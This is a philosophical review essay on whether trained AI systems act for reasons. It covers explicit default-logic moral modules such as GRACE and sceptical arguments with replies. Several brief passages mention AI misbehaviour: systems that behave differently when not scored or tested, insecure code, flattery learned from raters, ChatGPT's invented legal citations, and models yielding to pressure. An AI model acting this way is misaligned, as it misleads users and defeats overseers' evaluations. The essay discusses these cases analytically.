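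The researchers would also need a third copy, trained with explanations that sound equally sensible but don't justify the refusals. If the third copy's behaviour changed just as much when those explanations stopped being true, the first copy might only have learned to refuse whenever negotiations are mentioned. The researchers should not retrain the models between the change and the test, for the same reason that experimenters who spoil a rat's food don't let the rat earn more of it before the test.

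The classroom experiment is the closest to such a test so far, and the models failed it, because they wrote insecure code even without a class to justify it. They might still have used the reason if it had been in their prompt. A language model told in its prompt that salaries are secret until the negotiations end can often work out what to do once they have ended. Jose and Stastny's results suggest that a model can respond to an explanation in its prompt in ways it does not when it has learned the same explanation from documents. The classroom models also learned from examples of code that only briefly mentioned a class. Kutasov and colleagues' models are better candidates for having learned a reason, because they learned from careful ethical reasoning. The test would be to give them cases in which the usual objection to an action is absent and see whether they still refuse.

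## Systems that store reasons explicitly

Tests like these are meant to show which reasons, if any, a model has learned from its training. Some researchers prefer to write the reasons into a separate component that people can read and edit, and that limits what the trained system may do. They have developed this idea mostly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

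### What a single score leaves out

A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as one number for each step it takes. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the only justification such an agent can offer for its decisions is that it maximised the reward.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for delivering a package and 100 for pulling a drowning person out of a river. If it has time for only one, it rescues the person. If its owner then retrains it with 150 points for a delivery, the robot will deliver the package instead. The owner wanted faster deliveries and probably did not mean to change when the robot saves lives.

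In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) describe the flattening problem, in which a single function from situations to actions mixes the pursuit of a goal with the requirements that should limit it. They argue that this makes the function's decisions hard for people to understand, challenge or verify, and that its good behaviour tends to break down in unfamiliar situations.

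Adding up reasons can also lose the relations among them. Suppose the office assistant withholds information whenever a sum is above 0, and the sum rises by 3 if the employee shared the information in confidence. The assistant should tell if she releases it from the confidence or if a paramedic needs to know, and subtracting 4 in either case gives the right answer. But a release cancels the confidence, whereas an emergency outweighs it. Suppose the employee says the assistant may tell anyone about her promotion, which was never confidential, and a man who wants to harass her asks about it. The risk of harassment adds 3, the release subtracts 4, and the assistant tells him. It has treated the release as a reason to tell, when a release only removes one reason for silence.

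A network with a middle layer can avoid this mistake and represent far more complicated relations. In a chapter of *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), Joris Graff describes a proof by Artur d'Avila Garcez and colleagues that three-layer networks can reproduce the conclusions of a large class of logic programs, including programs whose rules have exceptions. So the flattening argument fails as a claim about what networks can represent.

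The argument is stronger when it is about training and oversight. If the training examples include no harassers, an assistant that only adds up reasons gets the same scores as one that treats a release correctly. Even if a network has learned the right relation, its developers cannot look it up directly, and any correction requires more training, which may change other behaviour.

### Reasons as defaults

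To get from reasons to a conclusion, the separate component in most of these designs uses a method taken from the philosopher John Horty. Horty (2012) represents a reason as a default, a rule that holds unless something defeats it. A theory consists of facts, defaults, and an order of priority among the defaults, which may leave some pairs unranked.

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply this to a robot that must carry a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot meets someone on the bridge, it pushes them in. It has two defaults:

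someone is on the bridge → wait

someone is drowning → rescue them

Now suppose that someone is drowning and someone else is blocking the bridge. One of the facts is that the robot cannot both wait and rescue the drowning person.

To find out what the robot ought to do, one considers each set of defaults that it might act on, which Horty calls a scenario. Relative to a scenario, a default is binding if it passes three tests. The facts and the scenario's conclusions must imply its premise. They must not contradict its conclusion. And there must be no default of higher priority that also applies and whose conclusion rules it out. A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it. With two defaults, there are four scenarios to check:

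| Scenario | Binding if neither default has priority | Binding if rescue has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Wait, rescue | Rescue |
| Wait | Wait | None |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Both | None | None |

If neither default has priority, "wait" and "rescue" are both proper scenarios, because each contains exactly the default that is binding relative to it. Baum and colleagues conclude that the robot ought to do one or the other, and they let it choose at random. If rescue has priority, only "rescue" is proper, so the robot ought to rescue.

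A default can also be about other defaults. Its conclusion may be that one default has priority over another, or that one no longer applies. The office assistant could therefore have one default that switches off its duty of confidence when the employee releases it from that duty, and a separate, higher-ranked default for emergencies. This keeps the two cases distinct, a difference the simple sum lost.

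### A robot that accepts corrections

In the design by Baum and colleagues, the robot learns to deliver packages by ordinary reinforcement learning, but a filter removes any action that conflicts with the robot's current obligations. For example, if the robot has chosen to wait, the filter removes the step south onto the bridge and leaves the other moves.

A "moral judge", who may be a person, watches what the robot does. Suppose the robot waits while someone drowns. The judge reports that it should have carried out a rescue because someone was drowning, whereas a low score would have shown only that it had done badly. If the robot has no default linking drowning to rescue, it adds one. It then ranks this default above every default it had acted on, so it will carry out a rescue the next time it faces the same conflict.

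Baum and colleagues published no tests of their design. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version, in a simulated grid world. A person's presence on the bridge was a reason not to push them off. The filter enforced that prohibition, while a separately trained network worked out how to reach people in the water. The robot learned its reasons and priorities from the corrections of a judge, which was a program with fixed rules, and its behaviour conformed to the obligations it inferred. Dargasz also compared it with an agent that had moral value built into its reward, and considers the results promising. They show that the mechanism works when the robot has accurate information about people's locations and the judge never contradicts itself. People's corrections may well be inconsistent, a problem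 that Baum and colleagues left for future work.

The learned priorities are also crude. After one correction, the robot puts rescuing someone above not pushing anyone off the bridge in every case, however likely the person on the bridge is to drown. Dargasz suggests that the robot is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person. Many people would disagree because this puts a second life at risk, but they could identify the priority they object to and change it without having to teach the robot to deliver packages again.

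### A therapy assistant under supervision

GRACE, the system that Jahn and colleagues propose, extends the design to other kinds of agent, including language models. A moral module uses the stored theory to work out which types of action are permissible. The original agent chooses among them, and a guard blocks any action that is not permissible.

Their example is an imaginary therapy assistant with two defaults, to protect sensitive information and to follow patients' wishes. A depressed patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Only the first default applies, because his location is sensitive, so the moral module instructs the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a default to report foreseeable harm and ranks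 it above the default to protect sensitive information.

The patient's next message also asks the assistant not to intervene. The new default outranks protecting his location, but no rule ranks it against following his wishes. The module therefore lets the assistant choose whether to report, and the assistant may consider how serious the risk is. If it decides to report, the guard checks that the number it calls is an emergency number.

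This arrangement makes mistakes easier to trace. When the adviser objects, the module can check whether it had permitted the action the adviser wanted. If it had not, the theory needs changing. If the assistant did something the module had ruled out, the fault is in the assistant and the guard. The system also depends heavily on people correcting the theory. In the example, the theory still allows the assistant to leave a suicidal patient alone if he asks it to, because nobody has corrected that yet.

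Jahn and colleagues report that simple versions of the system exist for reinforcement learners and for language models, and they are developing a full version. They still plan to measure how reliably the full system follows its norms, how much it reduces performance, and how well it takes advice from real people. There is no evidence yet that it behaves better in unfamiliar situations than a model that has learned from explanations.

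### Reasons that add up

Priorities cannot capture how weak reasons combine. Suppose you have promised to do something that will disappoint two friends. Your promise may outweigh either disappointment alone but not both together. In Horty's logic, if the promise outranks each disappointment, it outranks any number of them. One can add a default for the combination, but ten such reasons have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each might need its own place in the ranking.

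Graff's chapter proposes numeric default logic, which gives every default a strength. Reasons for and against an action add up, while considerations that affect other reasons multiply those reasons' strengths. If the promise has a strength of 3 and each disappointment a strength of 2, the total with one disappointed friend is 3 − 2 = 1, so you should keep the promise. With two, it is 3 − 4 = −1, so you should break it. Having made the promise to an especially loyal friend might multiply its strength by 1.5. The total with two disappointed friends would then be 4.5 − 4 = 0.5, so you should keep it. If the loyal friend releases you from the promise, its strength is multiplied by 0.

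Graff applies this to a self-driving car that can avoid two pedestrians only by steering into a guardrail and injuring its passenger. Both harms start with a strength of 1. The harm to the passenger falls to 0.8 because there are more pedestrians than passengers, and the harm to the pedestrians falls to 0.4 because they ignored a red light. The total for steering is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the car drives on. Graff acknowledges that the penalty for ignoring the light is controversial. Anyone who objects to it can find the number that represents it in the system.

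Because these calculations resemble a neural network's, developers might use gradient descent, which trains ordinary networks through small corrections, to learn the strengths from people's judgements. One obstacle is that some steps in Graff's system jump from 0 to 1. A small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output of such a step, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Graff called this kind of learning "an uncertain aspiration" in 2023, and the dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons* (Graff, 2026) sketches a procedure for it. The 2023 version also could not represent mutually exclusive actions, such as waiting and rescuing on the bridge.

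Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), learned the strengths of reasons by a different method, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the sets of weights that do best. They tested it on artificial cases, each with five possible actions, that drew on 50 considerations. After 200 training cases, it identified the permissible actions in about 90 to 95% of new ones. When they gave every consideration the same weight and did no training, accuracy was still 62 to 73%.

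Much of the success therefore came from knowing which considerations counted for or against an action and which ones modified others. Alcaraz and colleagues supplied this information for every case, and suggest that experts could do so in practice. The experiment thus does not show that a system with explicit reasons can learn from examples the relations that training supposedly flattens.

### Recognising a reason and grasping it

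A stored theory is useful only if the system can tell when the reasons in it apply. The robot on the bridge receives a label whenever someone is drowning, and Baum and colleagues specified in advance which steps would begin a rescue. A real robot would need trained components to detect that someone is drowning and to identify those steps. Similarly, a therapy assistant has to distinguish a patient who intends to hurt himself from one who is quoting a song.

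These components can learn cues instead of reasons. If the component that detects information shared in confidence responded to medical words, the moral module would refuse to discuss even a public diagnosis. Its justification would look flawless because the conclusion would follow from the premise that the diagnosis was confidential, but that premise would be false. A component that has learned to recognise when it is being scored could also behave differently when it is not being scored.

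Graff argues in the dissertation that we cannot trust AI systems to respond to morally relevant features across a wide range of situations, though they might do so in limited domains. They lack the skill of seeing which features matter, and nobody has written that skill down as rules. The general claim looks too pessimistic, because language models are good at listing the considerations that usually bear on a dilemma. But some models did badly on scenarios with irrelevant details, and a moral module would depend on the ability to pick out the relevant ones. Storing reasons separately does let developers test this ability on its own, for instance by checking whether the system recognizes that an employee who mentions a job application is speaking in confidence.

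If recognition works, the robot rescues people because it represents that they are drowning, so it responds to a reason. It is much less clear whether it takes the drowning as a reason. Its default only links drowning to rescue. If someone replaced this with a default to wait whenever a person is drowning, the robot would follow it in the same way. Its theory does not represent what is bad about drowning, so the robot could not work out that it should also throw a rope or keep children away from the edge.

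A defeated default also has no further effect on the conclusions of Horty's logic. Once reporting the danger outranks protecting the patient's location, the moral module no longer requires the assistant to protect the location at all. Someone who treated the patient's privacy as a reason would still limit the disclosure to the emergency services.

The reasons stored in GRACE may not be the assistant's own, since the moral module could constrain an assistant that cared only about keeping patients talking. Jahn and colleagues do not claim that such a system is a moral agent, but they allow the assistant, in principle, to challenge the stored theory, though the adviser makes the final decision. If a language model objected that a patient's wish to be left alone should not outweigh his life, and could explain why, that would be some evidence that it grasped the reason. The objection would come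 from what the model had learned in training, since the stored theory does not contain it.

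## Arguments that trained systems cannot act for reasons, and the replies

Some philosophers and engineers would deny that a language model grasps reasons, however well it argues about them. They give at least five kinds of argument, each with different premises, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

### A complete causal description

Keshet's case against the moral responsibility of language models includes an argument about reasons, which runs roughly as follows:

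1. A language model's output results entirely from a learned mapping from text to probabilities, followed by a random draw.
2. Statistical correlations therefore govern the output, and reasons do not.
3. To act for a reason, a system must respond to it and own the resulting action as a commitment.
4. So language models do not act for reasons.

The random draw works like this. The network gives every possible next token a score z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

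P(tokenᵢ) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, the temperature, sets how random the draw is. Suppose the office assistant can begin only a refusal, which scores 3, or an answer, which scores 0. At a temperature of 1 it refuses about 95% of the time, and at 2 about 82%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of refusal approaches 100%.

Keshet is right that such randomness is not choice, but the random draw happens only after the network has computed the scores. If refusal scores 3 because the employee spoke in confidence, and would otherwise have scored −2, the confidence made a difference before the draw. Engineers can also remove the draw by always taking the most probable token, and we would still have to ask whether reasons guide the output.

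The first premise is true of language models, but something similar is presumably true of people. A complete description of a brain might mention only cells, chemicals and some random noise. Davidson holds that a reason can be one of the causes of an action, in which case a complete causal description does not exclude reasons. Keshet accepts that an action can be free even if earlier causes determined it, provided that the agent responds to reasons, so his argument does not depend on determinism either.

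The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which doesn't follow from the first. The network learned from correlations in its training data, but an internal state produces its answer, and that state could represent the confidence. Researchers can investigate this by altering the state.

On the third premise, Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. One could test this by showing the model both statements. More fundamentally, he argues that a model's states mean nothing to the model itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it, whereas a person's thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to that person.

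Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Keshet replies that equivalent inputs and outputs would not make a system's states meaningful to it. But most functionalists also care about causal roles inside the system. If representing that something was shared in confidence leads the assistant to avoid hinting at it, warn a colleague and accept being released from secrecy, Keshet needs to say what is still missing. If the answer is experience, his argument depends on consciousness, and the learned mapping no longer matters much.

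### Norms on a single scale

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no improvement in training could make a system responsive to norms:

1. A norm governs a system only if the system treats some violations as ruled out, not just as costly, and can stop when it is about to commit one, whatever it would gain by continuing.
2. Training with a reward puts everything of value on one scale and produces a system that always seeks the highest score.
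3. Such a system will cross any boundary for a large enough gain, and never simply stops.
4. So no norm governs it.

If accuracy is worth 100 points, for example, the system will say something false whenever that earns 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma contrasts an autopilot, which keeps calculating when its instruments contradict each other, with a pilot who stops because it would be wrong to go on. Fabricated citations are supposed to be a symptom of the same inability. In a 2023 court case, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told them the cases were real when they asked.

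The second premise rests on a confusion between training and what it produces. Sarma considers the objection that evolution also selected people by a single standard, reproductive success, and replies that evolution produced mechanisms that follow their own logic and do not calculate fitness as they operate. But the same may be true of a trained network. The reward adjusted its weights, and is usually absent when people use the model.

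A model also does not search for the most probable complete response. Suppose it always takes the most probable next token. It may start with a token that has a probability of 0.6, but if the most probable continuation has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of 0.30. A first token with a probability of 0.4 and a continuation with a probability of 0.9 would have given 0.36.

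The third premise assumes that the competing gains have no limit. If a false statement carries a penalty of 100 points and user satisfaction can never be worth more than 50, no amount of satisfaction will outweigh the penalty. A 1% risk of a false statement would carry an expected penalty of only 1 point, so the system might accept that risk to please a user. People accept such risks too, since anyone who talks about colleagues may accidentally say something they shouldn't. Sarma would say that even a large penalty is something the system weighs against gains, not a prohibition. But a system with a large enough penalty may never behave differently from one with a prohibition, so we would need evidence other than behavior to tell them apart.

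The first premise is too demanding as a general account of reasons, because most reasons can be outweighed. The reason to keep a secret, for example, is outweighed when a paramedic needs the information. Sarma also requires the system to stop without reasoning its way to that decision, because a faulty reasoner cannot reliably diagnose its own faults, and a second reasoner brought in to check the first would need a third to check it. The examples are a hand that jerks back from a hot stove and a timer that restarts a frozen computer. Both are reliable, but neither acts for a reason.

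Models give in to pressure, and Sarma is right to take this seriously. However, Sarma holds that observation can show that a system lacks the ability to stop but can never prove that it has that ability. Sarma treats a model's giving in as evidence that it lacks the ability, but a person's giving in as only a failure to use it, and nothing in their behaviour justifies the difference.

### What people approve of and what is right

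Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, warn against trying to get ethics out of data. Their reasoning suggests this argument:

1. Training data record what people do, say and approve of.
2. No valid argument leads from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion.
3. A system that learns only from such data has no other premises.
4. So it cannot justify any norm.

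Kim and colleagues illustrate the danger with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and was soon repeating their racist remarks. They ask what would justify adding a premise that machines ought to share our values. Learning from professional ethicists would not be enough, because their judgements are also vulnerable to bias. Kim and colleagues therefore want people to supply ethical principles, stated in formal logic, and machine learning to supply only facts. For instance, people might supply a principle against deceiving customers, while a trained component judged whether a particular advertisement would deceive them.

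This is a proposal about design, and Kim and colleagues do not conclude that a trained system could never act for a reason. That conclusion would require assuming that learning a norm means deducing it from the data. The second premise may well be true, but it concerns valid arguments, and learning is not an argument. The fact that people have written down certain sums does not imply that 68 + 57 = 125, yet a network can learn to add from those sums. Arithmetic, rather than the training data, justifies the network's answer. Children also learn about fairness largely from what adults do and approve of.

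Language models are trained on what people say, but that record includes arguments that most people are wrong. Old newspapers, for example, contain objections to slavery as well as defences of it. A model trained on them might learn to tell good arguments from bad ones, or it might learn only which ones were popular.

Because of the is–ought gap, testing whether a system agrees with what people approve of can't establish that it tracks normative reasons, unless we have grounds to think that people approve of the right things. For example, if the people who rate an assistant's responses like flattery, an assistant that matches their ratings perfectly will flatter.

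Kim and colleagues also doubt that networks can apply general rules. Someone who can think that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary can also think that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane, but a network that learns associations might manage only one of these. The 100 versions of BERT described earlier support part of this worry. Training did not guarantee that they could handle sentences with subject and object exchanged, but some versions became much better at it than others.

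### Seeing what matters

Suppose a care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine, and he refuses. Should the robot tell his family? Graff (2024) thinks it depends on whether the man can still make his own decisions, how overbearing his relatives are, and much else that nobody could list in advance. A rule to tell them if they are "appropriately concerned" would not help much, because people show concern in countless ways, from their tone of voice to how often they visit.

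Graff draws on philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition, such as John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who think that a good person sees what a situation requires. Nussbaum compares this skill to playing jazz. The argument is:

1. Moral competence requires seeing which features of a situation matter and how, and no finite set of rules captures this skill.
2. A machine that follows programmed rules therefore cannot have it in full.
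3. A machine that learns from examples could extend them in indefinitely many ways. People extend them alike because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, including similar bodies, reactions and upbringing.
4. Machines do not share our form of life, so we cannot be confident that they will extend the examples as we would.

Semler reports in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) that Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that robots cannot replicate moral judgement because morality cannot be codified. Semler replies that this is a problem with one way of programming machines. A machine need not deliberate by following a rulebook, and language models don't. One can therefore accept that morality cannot be codified without concluding anything about trained networks.

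Graff supports the third premise with image classifiers that call a panda a gibbon after changes to the picture that people cannot see. He argues that even if a network learned to act rightly often enough, we could not establish that it had. If a person makes a moral mistake, we can point out what she overlooked, ask her to imagine herself in the other person's place, and judge from her response whether she has understood. With a network, he writes, we can only retrain it and hope that the retraining worked.

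This description fits image classifiers better than language models. An employee can explain to the assistant that a hint betrayed her as badly as a plain statement would have, and ask it what else would betray her. Although the assistant has not lived our form of life, it has learned from an enormous record of it.

But Graff's worry about evidence remains. We infer that a person who apologises thoughtfully will act better, because in people the two often go together. A model may have learned from text to write thoughtful apologies without learning to act differently. The fourth premise is therefore a good reason to test how a model extends our examples, but not to assume that it will extend them badly.

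### Feeling the pull of a reason

In 2021 Carissa Véliz called algorithms "moral zombies", meaning that they might behave like moral agents but have no feelings. One version of her argument is:

1. To act for a moral reason, one must feel its pull and care about what is at stake.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure or pain can do this.
3. Today's AI systems feel nothing.
4. So they do not act for moral reasons.

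According to Semler, Véliz thinks we can understand other people's pain without having felt every kind ourselves, as long as we have some sense of what pleasure and pain are.

Semler answers the first premise by dividing responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. For example, Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that would harm nobody. To respond to the moral reasons here, he must notice that the short way would cause an injury, treat this as counting against it, and be able to choose differently if the facts were different. None of these abilities seems to require a feeling. People sometimes do what they think is right without feeling moved to do it, or when their feelings favor a different action.

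Semler disputes the second premise by arguing that desires need not be felt. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without the wanting feeling like anything. She adds that we can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without being able to imagine its suffering from the inside. An obvious objection is that everyone in these examples has felt something at some time. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her case is partly speculative, but she thinks the burden of proof lies with those who say that moral understanding requires at least a little experience.

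A confidence must matter to someone, but that could be the employee who shared it. Her interest in privacy can give the assistant a normative reason to keep quiet even if nothing matters to the assistant. Véliz's argument therefore works only if an agent must care about a reason in order to act on it. An unfeeling machine could care in the relevant sense if wanting something consists in a state's role in guiding behaviour. But if wanting requires a capacity for feeling, the whiteboard example shows only that beings with feelings can have some desires they do not feel.

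The third premise is plausible but hard to establish. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences, but they add that we understand very little about consciousness or its physical basis.

Semler argues that moral agents need not have feelings, but she doubts that existing systems are moral agents. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that the language models and reinforcement learners of the time lacked the beliefs, desires and intentions that intentional action requires. Researchers could find such states in later models without contradicting her claims about consciousness.

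### Who else the arguments would exclude

If an argument against machines also implies that people rarely act for reasons, something is wrong with one of its premises. The table applies each argument to three other cases:

| Argument | Animals | Small children | Adults acting from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Excluded, if a complete causal description leaves no room for reasons | Excluded, on the same condition | Excluded, on the same condition |
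| Optimisation | Probably excluded, unless they treat some acts as ruled out | Perhaps excluded, since many will break any rule for a sweet | Not excluded, if they could stop |
| Is and ought | Excluded, if they learn only from rewards | Excluded, if they learn norms only from what adults do and approve of | Excluded, unless they have some independent justification for the habit |
| Moral perception | Excluded from moral reasons | Not excluded, since adults are bringing them into our form of life | Not excluded, since practised perception is often habitual |
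| Consciousness | Not excluded, if they feel pleasure and pain | Not excluded | Not excluded, if feeling something at other times is enough |

The simplest version of the mechanism argument implies that nobody acts for reasons. Keshet's requirement of commitment avoids this result, but it probably excludes rats and toddlers. Excluding them is acceptable in an account of moral responsibility. Semler also denies that young children and animals are moral agents, in the children's case because they lack moral concepts. Excluding them is much less plausible in an account of acting for reasons of any kind. A toddler who hides a biscuit because her brother is coming seems to act for a reason, though not a moral one.

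The consciousness argument matches most people's judgements about these cases better than the other arguments do, but this supports it less than it seems to. In the animals we know best, the capacity to feel and the flexible pursuit of goals occur together, much as confided information and medical words did in the assistant's training examples. We therefore can't use our judgements about animals to determine which of the two matters. Machines that pursue goals flexibly but feel nothing would separate them, but those are the cases we disagree about.

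### Agency in degrees

Several philosophers reject the assumption that a system either is an agent or isn't. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, distinguishes five dimensions of agency:

- goal-directedness, or seeking certain states and maintaining them
- autonomy, or starting to act without someone's prompt and learning rather than relying on built-in knowledge
- efficacy, or affecting the world without somebody else's help
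- planning over a long period
- intentionality, which Dung defines as acting for reasons

One system is more of an agent than another overall only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, a person paralysed except for her eyes has little efficacy but can act for reasons, while a robot may change its surroundings a great deal without acting for reasons.

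Patrick Butlin argued in 2023 that some reinforcement learners already act for reasons. His examples are model-based learners, which represent what each action leads to and how valuable that outcome would be. Suppose a robot with a low battery estimates a 0.9 probability that one corridor leads to a charger and a 0.6 probability that another does. If charging is worth 10, the corridors are worth 9 and 6, so the robot takes the first. If the battery is full, charging is worth nothing, and so are both corridors. On Butlin's view, the robot represents a fact that counts in favour of its action, given its goals, and acts on that fact.

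Dung thinks this shows only goal-directed control, which the devaluation experiments found in rats. The brain also uses representations of possible outcomes to control fine movements, but people cannot reflect on these representations, which do not seem to be anyone's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them. Its beliefs need not be just like ours, but they must combine flexibly with one another and with different goals, have some internal structure, and change in response to new evidence.

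Dung presents these conditions as sufficient and leaves open whether they are necessary. So he and Butlin need not disagree about every case, though Butlin's robot would satisfy the causal account much more easily than it would satisfy Korsgaard's. Experimenters could test an assistant for Dung's conditions by checking whether its belief that an employee spoke in confidence combines with new goals, such as planning a meeting, and whether it revises its reasons when someone shows that they are poor.

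Chai and Railton describe agency as a combination of capacities too. (Peter Railton also raised the regress problem for Korsgaard.) An agent represents its surroundings and options, has goals, forms expectations, decides, plans, and learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened, and it does this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room have a few of these capacities in simple forms. A grain of sand carried by the current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

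Chai and Railton list regulating oneself in the light of norms as a further capacity of more sophisticated agents, so a system could have all seven basic capacities and still not take anything as a reason. They think AI agents will need some of this further capacity to be safe, because an agent that simply obeys is dangerous in the hands of a malicious user. Similarly, a child who always does what adults say is at the mercy of bad ones. From the age of three or four, children in many cultures resist requests they think are harmful or unfair. Chai and Railton suggest giving AI agents something like an upbringing, but warn that these agents lack the social dispositions that evolution gave people.

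### A test for commitment

Keshet and Sarma both say that language models lack commitments. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to test this. He thinks researchers are far from being able to read beliefs off a network's internal activity, so he relies on how the system behaves when its circumstances change.

Imagine two vegans. One eats meat when she is starving or when refusing it would be rude. The other eats it only when she is starving. Both have a commitment, and the second has the stronger one. In general, a commitment is stronger if the conditions under which it fails are only some of those under which the other fails:

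{starvation} ⊂ {starvation, embarrassment}

Someone who gives in only to embarrassment cannot be ranked against someone who gives in only to starvation, because neither set contains the other.

On Fleig-Goldstein's account, a system is committed to a goal if it keeps doing as well as its limitations allow when those limitations change. It must find another way when the task gets harder and use new resources when the task gets easier. Testers could apply this to the office assistant by having the employer flatter it, threaten it, or bury his question in a very long conversation. They could also give it more time to think and see whether it keeps confidences better.

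The test can distinguish a weak commitment from a norm with an exception. Suppose an assistant discloses a diagnosis to anyone who sounds desperate, but withholds it from impostors when it has longer to think. In that case, pressure had limited its commitment to confidentiality. If it still tells a real paramedic however long it thinks, its norm probably has an exception for emergencies.

By this standard, Fleig-Goldstein credits some trained animals and models with limited commitments. A dog that has learned not to take food from the table has a weak commitment, because it usually gives in when the temptation grows or the punishments stop. Dogs look guilty even when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding, so a guilty look doesn't show that the commitment is stronger. When users told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 was 7, it often agreed, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. He takes this as a sign that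 GPT-4 had a limited commitment to getting sums right.

The comparison alone does not show this, because GPT-4 might only have been more stubborn. One would also have to show that it gave way when the user was right. A more general objection is that a chess program can make better use of extra time and choose different moves when it has less. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that such a program could be committed to winning. Philosophers who side with Korsgaard will deny that the program takes anything as a reason to win. They can still use the test, since a system that gives way under slight pressure is a poor candidate for commitment on their account too.

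The test would also expose Kant's prudent shopkeeper if the testers made dishonesty profitable. A system that keeps its commitments only when it suspects a test would pass, unless it sometimes failed to recognize one.

### Responsibility and moral status

The sceptics hold that responsibility stays with people. Keshet assigns it to designers, deployers, users and institutions. Sarma agrees, and thinks this removes the supposed "responsibility gap", in which nobody seems to be to blame for harm by a machine that nobody could have predicted. But Sarma warns that companies often set quotas for the people who check a machine's work. A doctor with thirty seconds for each diagnosis can check only whether it looks right, so she can't exercise the judgement the company holds her responsible for.

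People who think machines have agency need not think machines deserve blame. *Against Coercion* suggests that current models respond to reasons to some degree. If so, we can sometimes correct an assistant by explaining what it overlooked, but it may still make little sense to resent it.

Fleig-Goldstein would base the response to a failure on its cause. Some causes excuse an agent, some leave it blameworthy but forgivable, and some show that it is not competent to do the job. A driver who misses a speed limit sign because another car swerves at him has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket, and one who repeatedly drives drunk should lose his licence. We have no settled view of failures peculiar to machines. For instance, language models often overlook information in the middle of a long document, and we would have to decide whether this excuses an assistant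 that misses a request for confidentiality there.

Chai and Railton suggest holding AI agents to account roughly as we do corporations, which courts can fine or break up although a corporation has no unified mind. The comparison is limited because a fine affects a corporation only if it has money and employs people who want to keep that money, and an assistant has neither. The fine would fall on the assistant's owner, and the closest thing to a penalty for the assistant itself would be to retrain or withdraw it. The company would still be responsible in either case, as it is when it hires a responsible adult.

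There may also be a middle position between full responsibility and none. Semler distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who are responsible for what they do. An assistant that was only the first kind of agent would do wrong by leaking a diagnosis, but nobody could properly blame it. She doesn't think existing systems are even the first kind.

The accounts disagree more sharply about moral status. An unfeeling machine could be a person by the standard of *Artificial Persons*. If moral status depends on sentience, the same machine could have duties to us while we owed it nothing for its own sake. Semler points out that her account allows for such agents, although philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent has moral status.

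Even a fully responsible machine might be unsuitable for some decisions. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that an unfeeling agent differs from a human one in moral status and emotional life, and that these differences can justify requiring a human decision where relationships or responsibility are at stake. For instance, a patient might reasonably want a person to decide with her whether to end her treatment, even if a machine would weigh the same reasons equally well.

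Conversely, a system that cannot act for reasons might still have moral status. A newborn baby does not act for moral reasons, but it is still wrong to hurt it. If a model could suffer, the arguments from mechanism, optimisation, data and moral perception would not justify ignoring its suffering. Véliz's argument is different, because its third premise is that today's systems feel nothing. If that premise were false, her argument would no longer show that these systems cannot act for moral reasons, and anyone who bases moral status on sentience would have to take their interests into account.
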